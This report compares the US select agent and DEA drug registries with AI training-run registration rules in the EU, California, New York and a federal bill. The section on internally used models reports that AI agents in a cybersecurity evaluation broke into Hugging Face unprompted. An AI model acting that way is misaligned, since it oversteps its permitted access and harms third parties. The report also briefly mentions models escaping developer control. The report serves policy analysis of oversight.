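# What the Select Agent and Controlled Substance Registries Show About Registering AI Training Runs

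## What the two registries are and how they work

The United States keeps two federal registries of people who handle dangerous materials. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, registers and inspects laboratories that hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins on a government list, such as the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. Nobody may hold, use or transfer them without registration unless an exemption applies. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, runs the other registry. Doctors, pharmacies, drug companies and scientists need a DEA registration to make, sell, prescribe or study controlled substances, the drugs that federal law restricts because people abuse them. Companies that trade in certain drug-making chemicals need one too.

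Both registries have operated for more than twenty years, so they are a useful record for anyone who wants to build a similar one for artificial intelligence. Most such proposals would register training runs, the computations that produce an AI model or train an existing one further. In a training run, a developer passes huge amounts of text, images or other data through thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A law can set a compute threshold and attach duties to anyone who trains above it, as laws in the European Union and California already do at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP respectively.

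People who want runs registered before they start argue mostly from timing. Very large runs need so much money and hardware that few organisations can attempt one, so officials could plausibly know them all. Once a run ends, the result is a file that anyone with access can copy and inspectors cannot recall. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them and cannot fully predict a model's abilities from the plan, so officials who first learn of a model at its release learn of it late. The comparison with the older registries is awkward, though, because an entry for a run that has not started records only an intention, while a vial of plague bacteria is already dangerous when a laboratory applies to hold it.

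### Select agents

The select agent rules grew in two steps, each after a frightening case. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial culture collection, using the letterhead of a made-up laboratory. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because no federal law stopped a private person from owning the bacteria. Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a rule that year requiring laboratories to register before they shipped or received listed agents. The rule did not cover laboratories that only kept agents they already had.

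In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and made 17 others ill. Because the 1996 rule tracked only transfers, federal officials had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 extended registration to possession and use. According to CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), the health secretary must keep a list of agents that could pose a severe threat to public health and review it at least every two years. The agriculture department keeps its own list for threats to animals and plants, and the two departments share responsibility for the "overlap" agents that appear on both.

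A rule that covered only new AI training runs would have a gap fairly similar to the one in the 1996 rule. It would give officials a list of who is training large models but miss anyone who only holds a finished model's weights, whether they trained the model before the rule began, bought it, downloaded it or stole it.

A laboratory that wants to work with a select agent starts by submitting an application called APHIS/CDC Form 1. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, the applicant describes the facility, lists the agents and toxins, names everyone who will have access to them, and describes the work, including the individual rooms where it will happen and each lead scientist's objectives.

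Each person named then undergoes a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by a unit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The unit looks for "restricted persons", people whom federal law bars from select agents on grounds such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful presence in the country. A clearance lasts three years. FSAP staff also review the form and visit the site to verify what the applicant wrote and confirm that the laboratory complies with the regulations. FSAP issues a certificate of registration only after the visit, once the laboratory has met every requirement. The certificate makes the organisation a registered entity and covers only the agents and work it names.

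Registered entities must renew their registration at least every three years. To add a room, an agent or a project, an entity applies to amend its registration, and FSAP approves or refuses the change. FSAP must also authorise every transfer of an agent in advance, and it authorised 231 in 2024. An entity that wants to leave the registry must document that it has destroyed its stock or transferred it to another registered entity, so it cannot leave just by letting its registration lapse.

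At the end of 2024, only 230 entities were registered to hold select agents, and 8,902 people had approval to handle them. Universities and other academic institutions made up 36 per cent of the entities, state and local government laboratories 29 per cent, and companies 17 per cent. The rest were federal laboratories and private non-profits. About half of the entities were registered for Tier 1 agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The number of entities has mostly drifted down since 2015.

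New entrants can wait years for approval. In 2024, FSAP had 15 applications from new entrants to review, only three of which had arrived that year. It approved seven, including one from 2019. Some of the wait may be due to construction and repairs rather than paperwork, but a developer planning a three-month training run could not wait that long.

### Controlled drugs and chemicals

The drug registry is older and much larger. Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act in October 1970, replacing more than 50 earlier drug laws, according to DEA's *Researcher's Manual* (2022). The Act set up a "closed system" of distribution. Every legitimate handler of a drug, from the factory to the pharmacy, must register unless exempt and account for each transaction, so a drug diverted from the legal chain should leave a gap in someone's records. The Act sorts drugs into five schedules by medical use,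 potential for abuse and likelihood of dependence. Schedule I, the most restricted, holds drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin and LSD, so doctors cannot prescribe them.

Applicants register by activity. The current regulation, eCFR's *Application for registration; time for application; expiration date; registration for independent activities* (the eCFR is the government's continuously updated online edition of federal rules), has separate categories for manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters, analytical laboratories, researchers, addiction treatment programmes and those who dispense drugs. The dispensing category is very large and includes doctors, hospitals and pharmacies. Someone who engages in two of these activities generally needs two registrations, and someone who stores drugs at two workplaces generally registers both. Manufacturers pay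 $3,699 a year, researchers pay $296 a year, and practitioners pay $888 for three years. Nobody may begin an activity until DEA has granted the application and issued a certificate.

For scientists the schedules matter a great deal. DEA issues one research registration for Schedules II to V and a different one for Schedule I, and a scientist who works with both kinds of drug must hold both. Applicants for Schedules II to V do not have to file a research plan. A Schedule I applicant must file a protocol, which covers:

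- the researcher's qualifications and institution;
- the purpose of the project and a detailed account of its procedures, including the number and species of subjects;
- each drug, the amount needed, the reason for that amount and where it will come from;
- the location of the work and the security arrangements for storing the drugs.

Health department officials judge the protocol's scientific merit, while the DEA focuses on diversion, the movement of legal drugs into the illegal market. The registration lasts about a year. To renew it, the researcher signs a statement that the protocol, drugs and amounts have not changed, or files a supplement describing the changes.

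The Schedule I protocol is probably the document in either registry closest to what a registry of training runs would collect. It describes a planned project, states how much of the controlled substance the project will use, and names a person and a place. A doctor's registration, by contrast, covers years of prescriptions that are not planned in advance.

Schedule I researchers are a very small share of DEA's registry. DEA's *Registration and Reregistration Fees for Controlled Substance and List I Chemical Registrants* (2020) counted 1,840,501 registrations in September 2019. Practitioners, mostly physicians, held 1,324,438 of them, and mid-level practitioners such as nurse practitioners held another 408,468, for a combined 94 per cent. Excluding pharmacies, hospitals, teaching institutions and chemical companies as well leaves about 17,000, under one per cent of the total. These include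 all researchers, manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters, analytical laboratories and treatment programmes. DEA put the number of registered Schedule I researchers at just over 590 in December 2017.

The number of DEA registrants has since passed 2.2 million, according to the Department of Justice's budget request for 2027. More than 1.9 million of them are medical practitioners, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). So a finding about "DEA registrants" is nearly always about people who write prescriptions. An error rate among doctors does not establish the error rate among researchers, who file different documents that different officials read.

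DEA registrants pay for the system. In 1992 Congress took DEA's diversion programme off the ordinary budget and told the agency to set fees that recover its full cost. The American Medical Association sued over the increase that followed. In 1995 an appeals court left the fees in force but made DEA explain what they covered and take public comment on the explanation. The fee account for 2026 is about $631 million, or roughly $290 per registrant. A doctor's fee works out to nearly the same amount, $296 a year.

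DEA estimated in 2020 that only about three per cent of the programme's costs came directly from investigations before registration and scheduled investigations afterwards. The fees can stay modest only because so many registrants pay them. A registry of training runs might have a few dozen registrants, in which case Congress would have to choose between very large fees and an ordinary appropriation.

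Until December 1993, nobody had to register to handle List I chemicals, the ingredients of most concern in illegal drug-making, such as ephedrine. eCFR's *Persons required to register* now requires anyone who makes, imports, distributes or exports such a chemical to register every year, for the specific chemicals involved and on a different form from the one drug companies use. A parent company or shareholder that does not itself handle the chemical need not register. There were only 945 of these registrations in 2019, but they are still relevant to drafting an AI registry because they cover the sellers of an ingredient as well as its users. A parallel AI rule would require firms that sell chips or rent out computing power to register, in addition to any requirement on the developers who train models with them.

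### Notification, registration and licence

Officials call all of this registration, but the word covers at least three different legal duties. Under a notification rule, a person tells an authority about an activity. Under a registration rule in the strict sense, the authority enters the person on a list. Under a licence, the person needs the authority's approval before starting. The regimes here mix the three freely:

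| Who | What has to happen before work starts | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered diagnostic laboratory that finds a select agent in a sample | Nothing; the laboratory reports the find and what it did with the material | Notification |
| Shop selling cold medicines that contain ephedrine or similar ingredients | The shop certifies its own compliance to DEA | Between notification and registration |
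| Doctor or other practitioner | DEA issues a certificate, chiefly on the strength of a state licence and a background check | Licence in law, closer to registration in practice |
| Company handling List I chemicals | DEA issues a yearly certificate | Licence |
| Schedule I researcher, ordinary route | DEA registers the researcher and approves the protocol | Licence for a project |
| Laboratory holding select agents | FBI check, site inspection, certificate | Licence |

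Both registries are therefore precedents for licensing training runs rather than merely registering them. The part of the select agent system that requires only notification is the duty of laboratories to report select agents they find while testing samples. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) received 1,484 such reports in 2024 from registered and unregistered laboratories.

The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) loosened the Schedule I licence by opening a faster route for studies that three federal departments (health, defence and veterans affairs) conduct or fund, and for studies of drugs that already have federal clearance for human trials. A researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II registration sends DEA a notice giving the substance, the quantity, proof that the study qualifies and proof of state permission. Under the Act, the researcher may begin 30 days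 after sending the notice, though BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026) counts the 30 days from when DEA receives it. The FAQ also notes that DEA does not approve the study. The researcher may hold only the amount stated in the notice, and needs a supplementary notice to get more.

The same Act contains two other designs that a drafter could copy. In the first, if the person sending the notice has no research registration, DEA must treat the notice as an application and, within 45 days, either register the sender or begin proceedings to refuse. This is still a licensing requirement, but with a deadline for DEA. In the second, a colleague at the same institution may work under a registered researcher's registration once DEA has the colleague's name and 30 days have passed without a refusal.

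How this works in practice is not yet clear. Interim rules were due in January 2026, but the Attorney General had still issued none a year after the Act passed, according to Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting*. The group campaigned for the new routes and opposed the rest of the Act.

A licence requirement can also be weaker for businesses that are already operating, as happened with medical marijuana. Under an April 2026 change to the DEA rules, a business that already held a state medical marijuana licence could apply to DEA within 60 days and keep operating while the agency considered its application. Until DEA decided, the federal requirement was in effect only a requirement to notify the agency. A new AI registry would plausibly treat developers the same way if their training runs were already under way when the law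 took effect.

### Informative and ceremonial entries

An informative registry entry is one that would probably read differently if the activity were riskier or the registrant were not complying. A ceremonial entry would read the same either way, because nobody checks it or acts on it. A regime can be strict on paper and still produce ceremonial entries.

Suppose a university lists a laboratory room on Form 1 for work with plague bacteria. Inspectors visit before FSAP issues the certificate, and if the room lacks the containment the work requires, the university must fix the problem before it gets one. An official who later finds that room in the database therefore has evidence about the room itself, at least as it was on the day of the visit.

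The training declaration on the DEA form for medical practitioners is ceremonial. Since 2023 nearly all of them have needed eight hours of training in treating patients with addiction, and they tick a box to declare that they have met the requirement. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that DEA collects no evidence of the training unless an investigator asks for it later. The online system does not pass on an application unless the box is ticked, so every entry carries the same mark and officials cannot use it to tell a trained practitioner from an untrained one.

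The two kinds can appear in the same form, and a registry with light requirements can produce informative entries. The notice that a Schedule I researcher sends under the 2025 Act needs no approval. But if a federal grant pays for the study, the notice includes the grant number, and DEA can ask the department that made the grant to confirm it, so a researcher who invented a grant would run a real risk of being caught.

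A high approval rate does not prove that a licence is a formality. DEA said in a January 2018 announcement that it had approved every researcher who submitted a valid proposal. The work of writing a protocol may have kept weak projects from reaching the agency, or officials may have been willing to approve almost anything. The approval rate would be the same either way. A record of how often officials sent protocols back, and what changes they asked for, would help distinguish these cases.

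The obvious first field on a registration form for a training run is the planned compute. That figure would be informative if officials could compare it with something the developer does not control, such as a cloud company's billing records or a chip supplier's sales. A box where the developer affirms that its safety procedures are adequate would have the same defect as the doctors' training box, unless someone asked to see the procedures.

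## AI rules that already ask for registration or notice

An ordinary DEA registration covers a person or company, while a Schedule I protocol describes one project. AI rules divide in a similar way. Under some, a developer registers by filing its name, address and owners, and the entry is the same whether it trains one large model that year or ten. Under others, the developer would file again for each large run it planned. The European Union takes a middle approach and asks for a notice about each model, which may go through several rounds of training.

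The rules below require notice or registration, but none makes a developer wait for an official to approve a run. The two older registries, for select agents and controlled substances, are stricter.

| Rule | Who tells whom | What the filing describes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never adopted) | Developer tells the Bureau of Industry and Security | Current and planned runs, and large computing clusters | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |
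| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Provider tells the European Commission | One model and its training compute | Within two weeks of knowing that it will pass 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Incidents; for large developers, also risks from internal use | Within 15 days of an incident; normally every three months for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developer tells a new state office | The company | Before developing, deploying or operating a model above 10^26 FLOP; renewed every two years |
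| FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) | Large developer tells the Commerce Department | The company | Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after the company first qualifies; renewed yearly |

### The American rule that lapsed

The United States came closest to registering training runs under President Biden. In October 2023 he signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report any current or planned training of a model above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the training process, who held the weights and how the model did in safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total power.

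In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making this routine. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it was training a model above the threshold or planned to within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, quotes the bureau's reason for asking about cybersecurity: officials cannot rely on a model unless they can tell that it would withstand an attack. That is in Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

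The six-month window would have given officials early warning of most large runs, since companies book the hardware well ahead. But if a company decided on a run in January and started it in February, officials might not have heard about it until the quarter was over.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the bureau never issued a final rule. The order had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, and critics thought it a poor basis for permanent peacetime reporting. A new president could end the scheme without Congress, whereas only Congress can repeal the statutes behind the select agent and drug registries. The government also kept the companies' answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

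### The European notice

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will, according to the current legal text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning harm on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The provider is roughly the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based.

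Advance knowledge is enough to start the notice period, so notice can be due before training begins. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer has to allocate computing power before the main pre-training run, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and should therefore estimate the total before that run starts. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

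If a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its notice is due by 15 March. If it starts training on 3 March and files on the last day, officials learn of the run twelve days after it began. The Act also requires notice "without delay", so a company that deliberately waits might have to explain why. A developer that expects to use only 8 × 10^24 FLOP files nothing at first, but it should keep counting, because later fine-tuning adds to the total and can take the model over the threshold.

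The provider gives its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number. The guidelines list nothing about start dates, data centres or security. The notice therefore contains much less than a Schedule I protocol, but the explanation of the method makes the number more useful because officials can check it. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's research centre, describes one way to estimate compute from the hardware and another from the model's parameters. A provider that reports a figure based on chips and running time should get a similar figure from the size of the model and the amount of training data. If the two are far apart, officials can ask the provider why.

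The most detailed filings will probably come from providers seeking an exemption. A provider can argue in its notice that its model, although above the threshold, is not among the most advanced. The Commission expects the provider to support this argument with actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. Planned safety measures are not grounds for an exemption. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission grants the exemption, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

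The Commission also treats a model as the same model from the start of pre-training until the end of its use. If a company notifies the Commission of a model and puts it through another huge training run a year later, the guidelines count that run as part of the same model's life and apparently require no new notice. A different company that does the extra training becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's entries could therefore match the number of models fairly well and still miss many of the large runs.

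A provider that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can classify the model without the provider's cooperation. The duty to notify began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A few days before fines became available, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the Commission's model evaluation unit at 36. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

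### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports from AI developers but does not create a registry. A developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a safety framework.

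New York, whose RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, added a registry. The state opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, according to the governor's press release in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. DIGIT, the office that runs the portal, is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator.

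The statute, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), sets out what a company must file:

- its identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York;
- its owners, meaning anyone with 5 per cent or more of a private company (including former owners from the past five years) or 50 per cent or more of a listed one;
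- three contacts, the first of whom answers official questions.

Nothing on this list concerns models, compute or training. DIGIT has the power to add such questions to its form, but the Act does not require it to. The ownership field will also be blank for most listed companies, since few have a majority owner. Most of the entry is ceremonial in the previous section's sense, because it would be the same however dangerous the company's next training run was.

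The filing still gives officials someone to call in an emergency. DIGIT must also publish the list of companies that have filed, without their contact details. So few companies could be on it that a journalist or competitor would quickly notice a missing name, whereas DEA's list is far too long for that.

The Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current filing. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, a company counts as a frontier developer only once it has started training such a model. A newcomer therefore does not have to file before its first frontier training run begins. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which could delay the duty further.

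The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.07 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. The fine probably matters less than the embarrassment of breaking the law and the larger penalties elsewhere in the Act. Those penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state will divide the cost of running the scheme among the registered companies.

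The Act does not cover some companies that matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Like the 1996 select agent rule, the New York law therefore does not cover mere possession, so a company that only holds a model's weights has no duties under it.

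New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York's report must include the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Theft of a model's weights qualifies only if someone dies or is hurt as a result, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That threshold is odd compared with the rule for select agent laboratories, which must report a stolen vial whether or not anyone falls ill, because waiting for an illness would make it too late to look for the thief.

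New York is still hiring staff for DIGIT, its new AI oversight office, which made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November, the state attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed its own law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

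### Models that stay inside the company

California and New York require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally, perhaps to write code or run experiments, does not have to publish one. Such a model can still do damage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had asked the agents to do anything.

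The European rule covers some internal use. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that a laboratory uses only for research on its next model. The Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't have to give notice until it decides to put the model on the market.

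California asks large developers for a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This covers unreleased models without anyone having to define a release. But the summaries are hard to check, and the interval is long enough that a developer could finish training a model in January and rely on it heavily for weeks before the state received anything about it.

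New York requires a company to register if it develops or operates a frontier model, even if it keeps the model private, but the filing does not mention the model.

### What officials have received so far

Very little about these registrations and notices is public. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. Searches in early December 2026 found no official list or count of notices received, though one may exist. New York's deadline had not yet arrived, but the state's published list will eventually show who has registered. Incident reports in New York are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny.

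The rules are harder to judge without a count of the notices the Commission has received. An outsider could compare that count with the number of large models on sale in Europe and get a rough idea of who had not filed.

States may also struggle to see each other's reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests sending confidential reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

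### Proposals

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July. Its registration clause, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows New York's almost word for word and also requires only the company to be registered. The penalty is $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

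The bill has a better test of size than New York's, which counts only revenue and so would miss a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but had nothing to sell yet. The bill covers companies that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and took in more than $50 million in revenue. That would include most heavily funded start-ups, though one with no customers could still be left out.

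Officials would learn more from other parts of the bill. About every three months, large developers would report on the risks of using their models internally. The largest would have to hire a licensed outside body, with access to unredacted records, to assess how they manage risk, including in their internal use of models. That body would report to the Commerce Department at least twice a year. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But the department would not receive a list of planned runs.

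Belfield's 2025 paper builds on a voluntary promise that sixteen AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess risks "before and during training" and share sensitive details with governments. Belfield suggests that before a run starts, a company could share the expected dates, the compute, a description of the data, the model's expected abilities, plans for monitoring and testing the model, and the location, power and security of the computing cluster.

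The best argument for such a list is that officials can check its items against one another, which they cannot do with New York's filing. A cluster that performs 10^20 useful operations per second for 100 days performs about 8.6 × 10^26. If a developer declares that cluster and those dates but only 2 × 10^26 FLOP of training, either the machines will stand idle most of the time or the declaration is wrong. Researchers also know roughly how a model's abilities grow with compute and data, so an implausibly modest forecast of abilities would stand out. Once the model was finished, officials could check whether the company had done the testing it described.

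There are reasonable objections. Developers change their plans, so some notices would describe runs that never happen. Rivals could use a leaked start date or compute figure to infer a company's costs and release schedule. A detailed description of the data might help copyright holders sue. A database with the location and security arrangements of every large run would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. Belfield proposes giving the sensitive parts only to governments, and points out that the largest clusters are hard to hide anyway. This addresses the risk from competitors better than the risk from spies, who may well find a government office easier to break into than a well-defended AI company.

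Belfield also argues that the paperwork would be a small burden because companies already have the information. That is probably true of a single notice to one government, but it is less convincing if California, New York, Illinois, Brussels and Washington each want a different form. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office promotes the FRONTIER Act partly as a way to avoid such a patchwork. For now, the forms overlap less than this might suggest, because most of them do not cover training runs.

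## Deciding what has to be registered

A registry needs a rule that people can apply before they start work to tell whether they have to register. The select agent and drug registries use four kinds of rule. They name things, such as Ebola virus or heroin. They define a class by its structure or effect, such as any genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They set a quantity, such as 1,000 milligrams of ricin. They also single out certain activities, such as making a listed bacterium resistant to a drug. Nearly every AI rule so far relies on a compute threshold, which is a quantity, so drafters should know how the other three have worked.

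### Named agents

Before adding an agent to the select agent list, the health secretary has to weigh its effect on people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments work against it. CDC breaks these criteria into narrower questions, such as what share of patients die, how long the agent survives in air and how easily someone could produce it. The agriculture department uses similar criteria, according to its *Biennial Review and Republication of the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Since 2018 it has also had to consider whether the harm to research on the disease from listing an agent would substantially outweigh the reduction in risk. The health department's criteria include no such test.

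Because the criteria are largely about misuse, some deadly agents are not on the list. The agriculture department removed African horse sickness virus, which often kills the horses it infects, reasoning that it would make a poor weapon because biting insects have to carry it from horse to horse. One commenter had objected that no vaccine was available in the United States. CDC decided against adding four hantaviruses, some of which kill many of the people they infect, partly because they are hard to grow in a laboratory. Whoever drafts an AI registry would also have to decide what it is meant to prevent. A registry for models that could help someone build a weapon might need different criteria from one for models that could escape their developer's control.

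The law requires a review of the select agent list every two years, but the latest one took almost five. CDC asked for comments in March 2020, published its proposal in January 2024 and put the changes into effect on 16 January 2025. It can add an agent much faster. In November 2021, during that review, it listed laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses, and it published the final rule in March 2023. A compute threshold left unrevised for five years would be badly out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow at least a thousandfold in five years.

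The biggest change in January 2025 was the removal of three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and usually give people a flu-like illness. Almost half of all registered entities, 112 of 236, were registered for at least one of them. Of the 335 comments on the first notice, 325 favoured removing one or more species, and most of those came from people who wanted better vaccines for cattle and other animals. The Department of Agriculture agreed that the rules had in effect prevented trials in which vaccinated animals live alongside naturally infected ones. CDC added that only 1 or 2 per cent of untreated patients die, that antibiotics work and that people rarely infect each other.

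One of the few opponents made a good point about lost information. This commenter wrote that *Brucella* was the infection that clinical laboratories most often reported their staff catching at work, and expected hospitals to stop reporting exposures once it was off the list. CDC answered that the disease is easy to recognise and treat, which does not address the loss of reports. In 2024 laboratories reported finding the three species 240 times, about one in six of all identifications in the Federal Select Agent Program's annual figures. Health and livestock authorities still collect reports of the disease itself through other systems.

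CDC expected the removal to take only three entities off the registry, because the other 109 held something else on the list. It expected no change in costs for those 109. The main gain was probably the experiments they could now run.

CDC also dropped a plan to narrow the entry for "monkeypox virus" to clade I, the more dangerous of the virus's two main variants. The tests that laboratories were using could not tell the variants apart, so a laboratory with a positive sample might not have known whether the rule applied. CDC kept the broad name and exempts a laboratory only if it can show that it has the milder variant. A rule that required developers to register any model "able to help build a biological weapon" would be even harder to apply, because nobody can test a model before it is trained.

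### Quantities, tiers and restricted experiments

The rules exempt amounts of a toxin too small to cause a mass poisoning. Each lead scientist may hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 1 milligram of botulinum toxin without registering, according to eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*. Officials have raised both limits since about 2008, when an archived federal table, *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation*, listed 100 milligrams for ricin and half a milligram for botulinum toxin. The latest change doubled the limit for one group of cone-snail toxins. CDC based it on Department of Homeland Security models of attacks in which victims inhale or swallow the toxin.

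People can get around a quantity limit by splitting what they hold. Three lead scientists in one building could have 900 milligrams of ricin each, 2,700 in all, and none of them would have to register. The rules partly address this by requiring anyone who passes on an exempt amount to first identify the recipient and record a legitimate need, and to report suspicious activity to CDC. A developer could similarly split a training run by training in stages or having a subsidiary finish it, and the cloud provider would be well placed to notice.

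Living agents have no minimum quantity for registration, because a few cells can grow into many. Model weights are more like bacteria than a toxin such as ricin in this respect, since anyone with one copy can make a thousand.

The list also covers genetic material that could produce a listed virus and genes that a cell could use to make a listed toxin. One commenter asked CDC to cover partial sequences as well. CDC agreed that making agents from synthetic DNA was getting easier but promised only further review. Another commenter wanted a system based on risk instead of a list, and CDC replied that the statute requires a list. If Congress specifies in an AI statute what kind of rule decides which training runs must be registered, the agency will have to use it too.

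Some exemptions for AI models could follow the rule for weakened strains. CDC can exempt a strain that no longer poses a severe threat, and it publishes the decision so that other laboratories can rely on it. The exemption ends if anyone restores the strain's virulence. Similarly, an exemption for a model that tests as weak should end if someone trains it further.

Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents, which are the most open to deliberate misuse, need tighter security, visitor screening and an occupational health programme for staff. In 2025 CDC moved Nipah virus, which kills 40 to 100 per cent of the people it infects, into Tier 1. Nine of the ten commenters opposed the move, mostly because they thought the case for including Nipah was no stronger than for other pathogens in the same risk group. The move cost almost nothing because all eight entities registered for Nipah already held another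 Tier 1 agent.

CDC planned to move the bacteria that make botulinum toxin out of Tier 1, since the organism itself does not normally cause disease, and to keep the toxin in. It dropped the plan because a laboratory that grew the bacteria and then extracted the toxin would have had to change rules in the middle of an experiment. A tiered AI rule would cause similar trouble if it put a model and its fine-tuned versions in different tiers.

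The narrowest line in the programme is around restricted experiments, which need approval in advance even from a laboratory that is already registered for the agent. These are experiments that:

- give a listed organism a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make the disease harder to control;
- make DNA carrying the genes for an extremely potent toxin, which at present means only botulinum toxin;
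- create hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses.

The rule also covers possessing the results, according to eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, so a laboratory cannot avoid it by having someone else do the work. In 2024, FSAP received and approved two requests, both to make botulinum toxin by genetic engineering. With so few requests, officials have time to read each one closely. But the number of requests does not show how many scientists redesigned a project to stay outside the definition, or dropped an idea rather than ask for approval.

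An AI equivalent would list kinds of training, whatever their size. The list might include training on data about dangerous viruses, or training meant to remove a model's safety behaviour. President Biden's 2023 order partly did this by setting a much lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

### Drugs made to miss the list

Most dangerous pathogens come from nature, but a chemist can design a drug to avoid a list. In the early 1980s, underground chemists in California sold drugs closely related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, that were not on any drug schedule. The trade later moved online, where sellers offered new stimulants and synthetic cannabis compounds as "research chemicals", bath salts or plant food. Ordinarily, DEA can schedule a drug only after a scientific evaluation by the health department and public rulemaking, which take much longer than altering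 a molecule.

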